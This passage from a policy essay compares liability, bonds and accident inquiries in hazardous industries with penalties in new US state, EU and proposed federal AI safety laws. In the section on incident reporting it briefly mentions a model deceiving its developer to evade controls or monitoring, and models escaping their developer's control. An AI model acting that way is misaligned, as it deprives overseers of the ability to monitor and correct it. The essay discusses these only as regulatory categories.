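Bonds are often too small. Ho found in *Managing Environmental Liability* that bonds would not cover the average cost of plugging an orphan well in 11 of the 13 states studied. A fixed bond also covers a smaller share of the cost as plugging becomes more expensive. Plugging a well now typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*.

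Some studies have found that liability had less effect than expected on certain companies, or none. Alberini and Austin (2002) compared American states that applied strict liability to toxic releases with states that required proof of negligence. Accidents were less common under strict liability, except among the smallest firms. The theory predicts this for companies with little to lose, although states with strict liability may also have differed in other ways.

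Pollution by the chemical company DuPont, which Shapira and Zingales (2017) studied, is harder to explain by a lack of money. Akey and Appel cite the study for the argument that companies are well aware of their legal liability for pollution but may still do socially harmful things. A rich company might reasonably expect to pay late, or to pay less than the harm it caused.

Evidence also conflicts on whether companies take more risks when they are close to bankruptcy. Akey and Appel found the largest increases in pollution among parent companies in financial trouble, but they list several studies of other industries that found no such tendency. Those studies mainly examined risks to lenders, who can write conditions into a loan or charge more for it. People who live near a leaking waste site have no contract with the company, so it may be easier for the company to shift risks onto them.

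### Cheap precautions and countable harms

A small bond had a large effect in Texas. Boomhower estimates that an orphan well causes about $120,000 of expected damage, mostly by contaminating groundwater. That is about 18 times the bond for a well of average depth. The estimate depends on many strong assumptions, but the bond was clearly much smaller than the harm.

The incentive threshold is lower when care does more to prevent a penalty, which helps explain why this was enough. An unplugged well stays in place, and the state has a list of who owned it. Plugging the well therefore lowers the chance of a claim from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so the threshold is roughly the cost of plugging. That cost averaged $5,600 in Texas, according to one source, although the state spent about $23,000 a well when it had to plug the well and restore the site itself.

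In the running example, the threshold is about 6,700 times the cost of high effort. A modest bond that paid out only after a disaster would have almost no effect. It could work much as bonds did in Texas if it also paid out for something an authority was nearly certain to discover, such as a developer's failure to run a required test.

Texas confirmed 24 cases of groundwater contamination from orphan wells between 1993 and 2002, when it had about 1,159 such wells. From these figures, Boomhower calculated that an orphan well has at least a 2 percent chance of contaminating groundwater over ten years. Researchers could therefore treat a fall in orphan wells as a fall in risk, without waiting for more contamination. Nobody can yet make the same calculation for a skipped AI safety test, because there are no past disasters to count.

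These studies are most relevant to AI harms that some developers could pay for and others could not, such as the $100 billion accident. For such harms, a bond requirement might make poorer developers take more care or leave the work to richer ones, as it did with Texas wells. No developer could pay for a $10 trillion disaster, so none is rich enough to take over the work in that case.

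## Accident inquiries in other hazardous industries

Statistics are little help with disasters that happen once in several decades, and official inquiries are the main alternative. Investigators can question witnesses and read internal documents, so they often learn more about a company's safety effort than the regulator knew before the accident.

Accident inquiries examine failures. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, observed that weak regulation often gets attention only after a major accident. Companies that never had a disaster are rarely investigated. If inquiries found careless audits behind nine disasters in ten, better auditing might still prevent nothing, because nine in ten of the companies without disasters might have careless audits too. Inquiries can therefore show how a system of penalties fails, but not how often it works.

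### Piper Alpha and offshore safety cases

On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the night shift had restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve, and that gas condensate had leaked and ignited. He had to infer this because, as Loss Prevention Bulletin notes, little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers survived.

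Occidental had already faced action-based penalties. The government told Parliament that its inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, and that Occidental had been convicted over some of them (Hansard, 1990). Cullen thought this system paid too little attention to how the company managed safety. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp add in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made* that the detailed rules of the time encouraged companies to comply with them rather than study the dangers of each platform. The inspections and the prosecution are on record, but the effect of the rules on Occidental's attitude is an inference.

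Cullen recommended that operators be required to make the case for their own safety, and regulations followed in 1992. For each installation, the operator had to show the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) that it had adequate systems for managing safety and had reduced the risk of a major accident as far as was reasonably practicable. After November 1995, it was illegal to operate an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted. An operator that could not run its installation would lose all the income from it, which is a larger penalty than most fines.

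HSE never used this penalty on the existing installations. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE accepted all 225 of their safety cases, although many operators first had to promise major improvements. By March 1995, HSE had raised 13 problems that operators had to solve before it would accept their safety cases, and another 575 that might have led to a refusal. Under the threat of refusal, one operator agreed to replace six mooring lines, and the owner of a drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain.

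The number of lives this saved is much harder to estimate. In *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), HSE compared the risks at 13 installations before and after planned improvements. Expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19, about 70 percent. These were predictions based on the operators' own calculations, and three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the reduction. HSE also warned that the regulations were probably not the only cause of the reduction. The regulations had cost the industry about £1.2 to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

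Companies had started spending before the regulations existed. The industry expected to have spent £750 million on safety by the end of 1990, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations*. When researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies for HSE, nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve mainly credited Cullen's report. Some companies may have acted early because they knew the regulations were coming, so these answers do not separate the effect of the regulations from the shock of the disaster.

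Oil and gas leaks are a better measure because they are common and can lead to explosions. Acheampong and his co-authors found that leaks fell by 3.2 percent a year from 1995 to 2011, after allowing for the age, type and location of the installations. But when they also allowed for the oil price, the fall shrank to 0.8 percent a year and could easily have been due to chance. Their estimates for individual years show almost no change until 2004, more than a decade after the regulations, and then a drop of about 40 percent by 2008. The records in HSE's *Hydrocarbon releases system* also begin only in October 1992, so there are almost no earlier figures for comparison.

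Britain has had no offshore disaster comparable to Piper Alpha since 1988, and HSE (2022) counted four deaths in the ten years to 2021. That low number is encouraging, but the absence of another such disaster is weak evidence that the risk fell. Britain had one disaster of that size in the 23 years after its first offshore rig collapsed in 1965. If the risk had stayed at one such disaster every 23 years, there would still have been about an 18 percent chance of no repeat by 2026.

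Comparing industries also does not settle whether safety cases work better than other methods. Nancy Leveson (2014), a prominent critic of safety cases, pointed out in an email discussion that nobody had shown scientifically that they do, and that civil aviation has one of the best safety records without them. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Wilkinson reviewed a paper in which Leveson noted that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. But drilling for oil at sea is dangerous under any rules, and governments may require safety cases in the industries that worry them most.

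Outsiders also have trouble judging the quality of British safety cases. *Lessons from the North Sea* argues against copying the system in the United States partly because only company officials, regulators and sometimes workers' representatives may read a whole safety case. If AI developers' safety cases were equally secret, the public would have to trust the regulator to notice a bad one.

### The Nimrod safety case

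On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance plane caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent review, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Fuel had probably touched a very hot pipe. The plane's design had made this possible for decades, and the safety case prepared between 2001 and 2005 should have identified the risk. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the analysis. A Ministry of Defence project team managed the work and assessed the remaining risks, and QinetiQ, a defence company, acted as independent adviser.

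The review's executive summary describes failures by BAE Systems, QinetiQ and the project team. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including the one that probably destroyed the plane. It deliberately did not tell its customer how many it had left that way. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The project team did not read them carefully, and later rated the fatal hazard as tolerable. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

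A penalty for failing to produce a safety case would have achieved nothing here, because the ministry had one, and penalizing a bad safety case would have required someone to read it. QinetiQ was supposed to do so, but it approved the reports without reading them, so its approval was useless as evidence of the safety case's quality.

The Nimrod Review found that many of the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated its safety case as paperwork. A hot-air pipe had burst on another Nimrod in 2004, which according to the review should have served as a warning. A penalty might have made that incident expensive for the Ministry of Defence, but the ministry faced none and the planes kept flying.

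Pressure to cut costs was another problem. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the review, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20 percent over about five years. A former senior officer recalled that people had once needed to be on top of airworthiness to get ahead, but by 2004 they needed to be on top of their budgets. Over the same years, the ministry stopped doing full airworthiness audits. An official team had warned in 1998 that shrinking resources threatened the safety of the Nimrod fleet, but others in the ministry dismissed its concerns as crew-room talk.

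*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes similar incentives among consultants who wrote military safety cases. The consultants produced long documents partly to justify their invoices, and tended to give customers the answer they wanted. Auditors checked whether the consultants had followed the right process, not whether the aircraft was safe. Cullen had heard much the same complaint about railway safety cases when he investigated the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London.

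The unfinished hazard assessments and unread reports are the best-established part of the Nimrod story, because documents and witnesses confirm them. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted that it had failed to apply its own procedures properly and apologised. The physical cause is less certain. Most of the wreckage disappeared, and BAE Systems maintained that the cause would never be finally determined, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. The role of the budget cuts is a plausible inference from interviews and timing, but the cuts affected much of the ministry, and the review did not compare the Nimrod team with teams that faced the same cuts and did good work.

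Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases", so that authors would look for dangers instead of trying to prove that an aircraft was safe. He also wanted them to be short and written with help from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Very few people at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had known that the safety case existed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by hiring consultants to write a safety case that its own engineers never read. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider confirmation bias a credible objection to safety cases in general, and renaming them might not remove that bias.

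According to the *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations. They included an independent authority for military airworthiness. Until then, the Ministry of Defence had owned the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and decided whether that case was good enough.

### Boeing's certification of the 737 MAX

Civil aviation has a much better safety record than military flying or offshore drilling, but its regulators also depend on companies for information. Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

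The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, but the law lets it delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing paid these employees and chose them, subject to FAA oversight, much as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, according to the US House Transportation Committee's 2020 final report.

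Boeing told airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training for the MAX. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if the FAA required such training. The committee found that Boeing employees had discussed in 2013 how to describe the MCAS software so that it would not lead to more scrutiny and training. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test.

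Boeing had originally limited MCAS to unusual manoeuvres at high speed, but later extended it to low speeds. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had concealed this change from the FAA group that decided on training. The FAA then left MCAS out of its training report, and most pilots did not know the software existed.

Under that agreement, Boeing would pay $2.5 billion to avoid prosecution. Most of this was compensation: $1.77 billion for airlines and $500 million for the victims' families. The criminal fine was $243.6 million, the amount the department calculated Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training. By Bentham's reasoning, a fine equal to the gain is large enough only if the authorities always discover the deception.

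In 2024, after a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate compliance programme. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the deal. A new agreement in 2025 required Boeing to pay or invest another $1.1 billion, and the judge dismissed the criminal case that November, seven years after the first crash. A jury had already acquitted the only Boeing employee to stand trial, one of the two technical pilots.

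The crashes cost Boeing far more than its fines, roughly $20 billion including compensation to airlines and the cost of grounding the fleet for 20 months. Boeing could afford this, so it was not judgment-proof. Saving $243.6 million through concealment was a good gamble only if it raised the chance of a $20 billion loss by less than about 1.2 percentage points. But the people who concealed the change may never have considered that risk. They seem to have been worried about training requirements, and nothing shows that they expected MCAS to crash a plane. A penalty for harm has little effect on a decision if nobody making it sees that it could cause the harm.

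The contract with Southwest and the undisclosed simulator test are documented, and it is reasonable to infer from them that commercial pressure caused the concealment. It is less clear that the FAA would have prevented the crashes if it had done all the certification work itself. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. The FAA still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after the estimate.

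Delegated certification had also produced many aircraft with excellent safety records. Congress kept delegation, but in 2020 it required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA the power to approve the individual employees who do the certification work.

### Deepwater Horizon and the liability cap

On 20 April 2010, BP lost control of an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. An explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The rig belonged to a contractor, Transocean, and another contractor, Halliburton, had supplied the cement meant to seal the well.

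The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which had alarmed tanker owners, capped an offshore operator's liability for damages at $75 million, far less than the harm done. The cap did not limit clean-up costs or government fines, and it did not apply if the operator had been grossly negligent or had broken federal safety rules. BP soon waived the cap anyway. By 2018 the company put its total costs at about $65 billion, including $5.5 billion in civil penalties for water pollution and $4 billion to settle criminal charges.

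The rig cost BP about $1 million a day to run. If the liability cap had limited BP's losses to $75 million, a day of extra checks would have been worth the money only if it had at least a 1 in 75 chance of preventing a blowout. With $65 billion at stake, a 1 in 65,000 chance was enough. BP had a stock market value of about $180 billion before the accident, so it could pay the larger sum, and its lawyers presumably knew about the gaps in the cap. The cap therefore probably explains little of BP's behaviour, though it may have mattered more to smaller drilling companies.

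In 2011, a national commission appointed by President Obama to investigate the Deepwater Horizon blowout found that workers had misread a pressure test showing that the cement had not sealed the well. Federal rules did not require this test or explain how to do it, so a fine for breaking the rules would not have helped. The commission also found that BP and its contractors had made a series of decisions that saved time but increased risk, without any formal system for weighing the two.

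By then the well was almost six weeks late and more than $58 million over budget. The commission's chief lawyer said during the investigation that he had not seen a single case of someone consciously choosing money over safety. Whether BP knowingly risked safety to save money remains a matter of interpretation, even though the decisions are well documented.

Other explanations fit the theory and experiments better than a calculated gamble does. Managers saw the cost of delay every day, but the Deepwater Horizon had gone seven years without an injury that kept a worker off the job. Erev found that people who rely on experience tend to ignore a danger they have never experienced. BP had also agreed to cover Transocean's liability for pollution from the well, so Transocean, which employed most of the crew, had less to lose from a spill.

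The people who made the decisions paid little of the $65 billion. Prosecutors charged BP's two supervisors on the rig with manslaughter but later dropped those charges, and no BP employee went to prison. Shareholders bore most of the cost, and they had no way of knowing that anyone had misread a pressure test. An AI developer's shareholders would likewise not know that a safety researcher had been given a tight deadline.

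## The penalties that AI law now sets

Three American states have passed laws that fine the largest AI developers for their conduct, whether or not anyone suffers harm. California's law has applied since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although some of the main duties in Illinois start a year later.

The three laws share most of their wording. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and address catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing this risk and follow it. The developer must also publish a report with each new model, send the state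 summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, impose nearly the same duties but allow only 72 hours to report an incident.

| What the state can fine | Who could notice it | Where |
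|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete public document | Anyone who visits the developer's website | All three states |
| Missing summary of internal risks | The agency that should receive it | All three states |
| Misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Mainly employees | All three states |
| Unreported critical safety incident | Mainly the developer and its employees | All three states |
| Departure from the developer's own framework | Employees, and auditors in Illinois | All three states |
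| No yearly independent audit | The agency that should receive the report | Illinois, from 2028 |

The breaches that are easiest to notice, such as failing to publish a framework, reveal the least about safety effort, because a careless developer can publish one almost as easily as a careful developer can. By Holmstrom's criterion, the document's existence is therefore weak evidence of effort. Whether the company follows its framework is much better evidence, but California and New York don't require an outside audit of that. Both states rely largely on employees to report violations, and California lets employees who suffer retaliation sue.

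The fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains an equally powerful model must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty sections do not cover it. Smaller companies are also the least able to pay damages, so neither fines nor damages give them a strong incentive to put effort into safety.

### Rules that developers write for themselves

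Requiring developers to write a framework is management-based regulation, as Coglianese and Lazer describe it. The state lists ten subjects the framework must cover, such as cybersecurity and the decision to release a model, and the developer chooses the precautions. The developer can therefore reduce its chance of a fine by promising less.

California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each subject. New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one, which gives the state stronger grounds to challenge a vague framework. A developer can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This lets developers improve their frameworks as researchers learn more, but a developer about to miss a promised test could also drop the promise and owe no penalty for skipping the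 test.

### Incidents that need no report

The laws define critical safety incidents narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a model only if the theft results in death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophe. Loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

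California's bill originally covered more incidents, but an amendment limited some kinds of incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says that a federal draft from June 2026 did not require actual harm. California's narrower definition spares developers many reports about trivial events, but it also excludes many near misses, which are the best early evidence a regulator could get.

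A small fine also makes Kaplow and Shavell's condition for honest reporting hard to meet. Suppose California discovers 20 percent of concealed incidents. The expected fine for concealment is then at most $200,000, so a developer that expects a report to cost it more than that in lawsuits or lost customers would do better to stay silent. The states lower the cost of reporting by exempting these reports from public-records requests, but that does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the same facts in court.

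### Audits in Illinois

The audit requirement in Illinois has no equivalent in California or New York, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) points out. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, but does not have to judge whether the framework is adequate. This resembles Brundage and colleagues' second level of assurance, at which auditors compare practice with documents.

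Under the Illinois law, the developer and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Factories in Gujarat did the same under the old system, and their auditors missed most violations. Gujarat made plants change auditors after three years, while Illinois has no such limit. The Illinois law also doesn't provide for anyone to repeat part of the auditor's work, and its fines apply to developers, not to auditors who miss something.

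The developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. A bad audit does not automatically lead to a fine, but the attorney general can then sue if the report reveals a breach. A developer that skips the audit faces the same maximum fine as one whose audit exposes a serious departure from its framework. Since skipping the audit also keeps such problems from being disclosed, a company with a lot to hide might prefer that fine.

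### The caps and the threshold

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one (*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, 2026). The Illinois law sets the same limits. In the running example, the smallest sufficient fine for failing a rigorous audit was $333 million.

If that auditor's findings led to a $1 million fine, high effort would cost the developer $200 million and lower its expected penalties by $600,000 a year. A $3 million fine would raise the saving to $1.8 million. Fines of this size can persuade a company to write a report, which is cheap to write and easy for the state to check, but they are too small to motivate much safety work.

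Earlier versions of the laws had higher limits. California's legislature cut its cap from $10 million, and New York's original figures were $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 tied its fines to the cost of the computing power used for training, with limits of 10 percent for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

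| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Violations needed to reach $333 million |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million each | 334 |
| RAISE Act or SB 315 | $1 million, then $3 million | 112 |
| SB 53, earlier version | $10 million each | 34 |
| RAISE Act, original version | $10 million, then $30 million | 12 |
| Vetoed California bill, for a model that cost $1 billion to train | $100 million, then $300 million | 2 |

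The threshold comes from invented numbers, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. Even if high effort cost only $10 million a year, the fine would have to be nearly $17 million with the rigorous auditor.

### What the caps leave out

A developer could commit several violations at once. If it skipped a promised test and then claimed to have run it, it would have broken its framework and made a false statement, possibly in all three states. None of the laws defines how to count violations, for instance whether a safeguard that fails for 100 days is one violation or 100. If a court counted each day as a violation, fines in New York or Illinois could approach $300 million. Both of those states do set a daily fine of $1,000 for one offence, operating a model without filing a disclosure statement.

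A court order to stop using a model would be far more expensive. If the model earned $4 billion a year, the developer would lose $333 million a month. SB 53 mentions injunctions only for whistleblowers, but it preserves other legal remedies, and California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices. The federal government has also applied pressure without these laws. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

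Bad publicity could also cost more than the fine. The developer in the running example would lose $333 million if a scandal reduced its $1.2 trillion in assets by about 0.03 percent. But customers and investors have to learn of the breach and care about it, and they may care much less about a small risk to strangers than about a model that leaks their data.

The laws may have their largest effect in negligence suits. New York and Illinois do not let victims sue over a breach of their laws, and only California's attorney general can collect the fines under SB 53. But all three laws leave existing rights and remedies in place, so a victim can still sue for negligence, and complying with the laws does not by itself protect a developer from liability. New York's law also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, which would matter mainly in a lawsuit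 about that harm.

American courts often treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence if the law was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The plaintiff still has to prove that the breach caused the harm. That would be difficult if the developer filed a document late, but easier if it never installed a safeguard it had promised.

In the running example, better records could change the developer's choice. When a court recognised low effort in four cases out of five, the threshold under negligence was $1.25 trillion, slightly more than the developer had. If published frameworks and audit reports helped the court recognise it in nine cases out of ten, the threshold would fall to $1.11 trillion and the developer would choose high effort. This assumes that courts never blame a careful developer by mistake. Using frameworks as evidence also gives developers another reason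 to keep them vague, because a specific promise is easier to use against the developer who made it.

### Fines and product liability in the European Union

The European Union (EU) allows much larger fines. Under Article 101 of its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with more than about $11 billion in turnover could therefore be fined more than $333 million. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could begin imposing these fines, a year after the duties began. Companies that had a model on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

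The providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks these rules. It can also fine one that refuses to hand over documents or give access to a model, which is especially valuable when safety effort is hidden. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine depends on turnover, which is a poor measure of danger, so a small company with a very dangerous model might face a fine of at most €15 million.

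The EU is also about to widen an outcome-based penalty. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. Manufacturers must compensate people for death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data caused by a defective product, meaning one that is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Victims have to prove the defect but not negligence, so the court examines the product rather than the developer's effort.

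The directive also connects the two kinds of penalty. A court must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A breach of the AI Act might count, though courts have yet to decide how far this applies to general-purpose models. The directive does not cap total damages, but businesses cannot claim, nor can people who lose only money. In most countries, a company can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which weakens the incentive to research unknown dangers.

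The AI Liability Directive, which the EU abandoned in 2025, would have helped victims who sue for negligence. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault caused the harm. Negligence claims still depend on each country's law.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were under discussion on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

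| Proposal | Who would examine developers | Main way to influence them | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Safety standards, power to block models, liability | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | No release without approval | New Senate bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards | In the House since July; revised since |
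| Anthropic's bill | Evaluators whom the developer may pay | Court order against a model that poses an imminent danger | Private draft from October |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in combining outcome-based and action-based penalties. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, much as the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would. Evaluators inside the company could also see some of the effort that an outside auditor misses, and they would work for the government, unlike the Boeing employees who certified the 737 MAX. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also includes plans for civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, and Hashim and colleagues consider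 this delay its biggest problem.

The MONITOR Act relies on approval before release, as Britain does for offshore oil installations. For a model like the one that earns $4 billion a year, a month's delay would cost as much as the $333 million fine. A careful developer would lose just as much if the reviewers were slow, so the incentive to be careful depends on how much sooner they approve good work than bad.

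The FRONTIER Act, as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first introduced it, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Trahan's revision would keep stronger state laws, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Like the MONITOR Act, the FRONTIER Act depends on independent organisations whose own effort is hard to observe. One supporter, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that these verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. For very rare disasters, holding verifiers accountable for outcomes would have the same weakness as holding developers accountable for them.

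Anthropic's draft sets a much higher bar for government action. To stop a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing over 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, a catastrophe as large as those in the state laws. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend the model. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

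In the running example, low effort causes $2 billion of expected harm a year, but a judge might well not consider a 1-in-5,000 yearly risk imminent. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline that goes further. It includes evaluators with employee-like access and government authority to block models that fail safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

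Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would set larger fines. The bill, which is in a House committee, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Its fines of up to $2 million a day could reach $333 million in 167 days. For defying an emergency order, the maximum would be $20 million a day, which would reach that total in 17 days. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that in September senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. That would shift the burden of proof to the developer, as a safety case does. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill to make it easier to sue developers for damages.

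Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, and some Republicans support rules for the most advanced models. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

### The White House accord

For now, the main federal commitment is voluntary. In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that includes internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The White House has since given developers until 31 December to hire the external auditors. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

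Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses the deadline owes no fine. It might still worry about its reputation, or about an administration that has already made one developer suspend its models. A company would meet the deadline as well by hiring a lenient auditor as by hiring a rigorous one.

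## How AI developers have behaved so far

Of the three state laws, only California's has been in force long enough for anyone to accuse a developer of breaking it. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, has accused OpenAI more than once in 2026.

### Missing risk ratings at OpenAI

In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it promised to rate each new model from one to three in four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing any of these ratings. The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times.

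OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published assessments of the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and given GPT-6 Astra the highest rating for cyberattacks, "critical". So it had disclosed at least one unfavourable result. But according to the Midas Project, the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, the danger OpenAI itself had been warning about.

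Anyone can check that the ratings are missing, but the claim that their absence breaks the law is still only an allegation. OpenAI's staff may have assessed loss of control without publishing the result.

OpenAI could be fined at most $3 million for three violations, or $12 million if a court counted each missing rating separately. Rating models it had already tested would probably have cost less than that. If OpenAI knew it was breaking the law, the prospect of a fine did not deter it. It may have thought a fine unlikely, or it may have believed that its older kind of assessment was enough.

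The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The California Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but did not say whether it would act on the complaint. No fine under SB 53 appears to have followed either complaint.

California is still working out how to apply the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policies, with government bodies verifying what companies disclose. A missing loss-of-control rating matters by that standard because it is the kind of evidence the state wanted. Ten months after the law took effect, the report still discusses which companies such laws should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also finds that California needs a stronger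 supply of evaluators and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

Several of the report's contributors have since changed jobs. One now works for California's emergency services office and another for Anthropic. Dean Ball, who proposed the safe harbour for certified developers and advised on the report, now works for OpenAI. These moves don't discredit the report, but they show that developers can hire the few people able to verify their safety claims.

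### The break-in at Hugging Face

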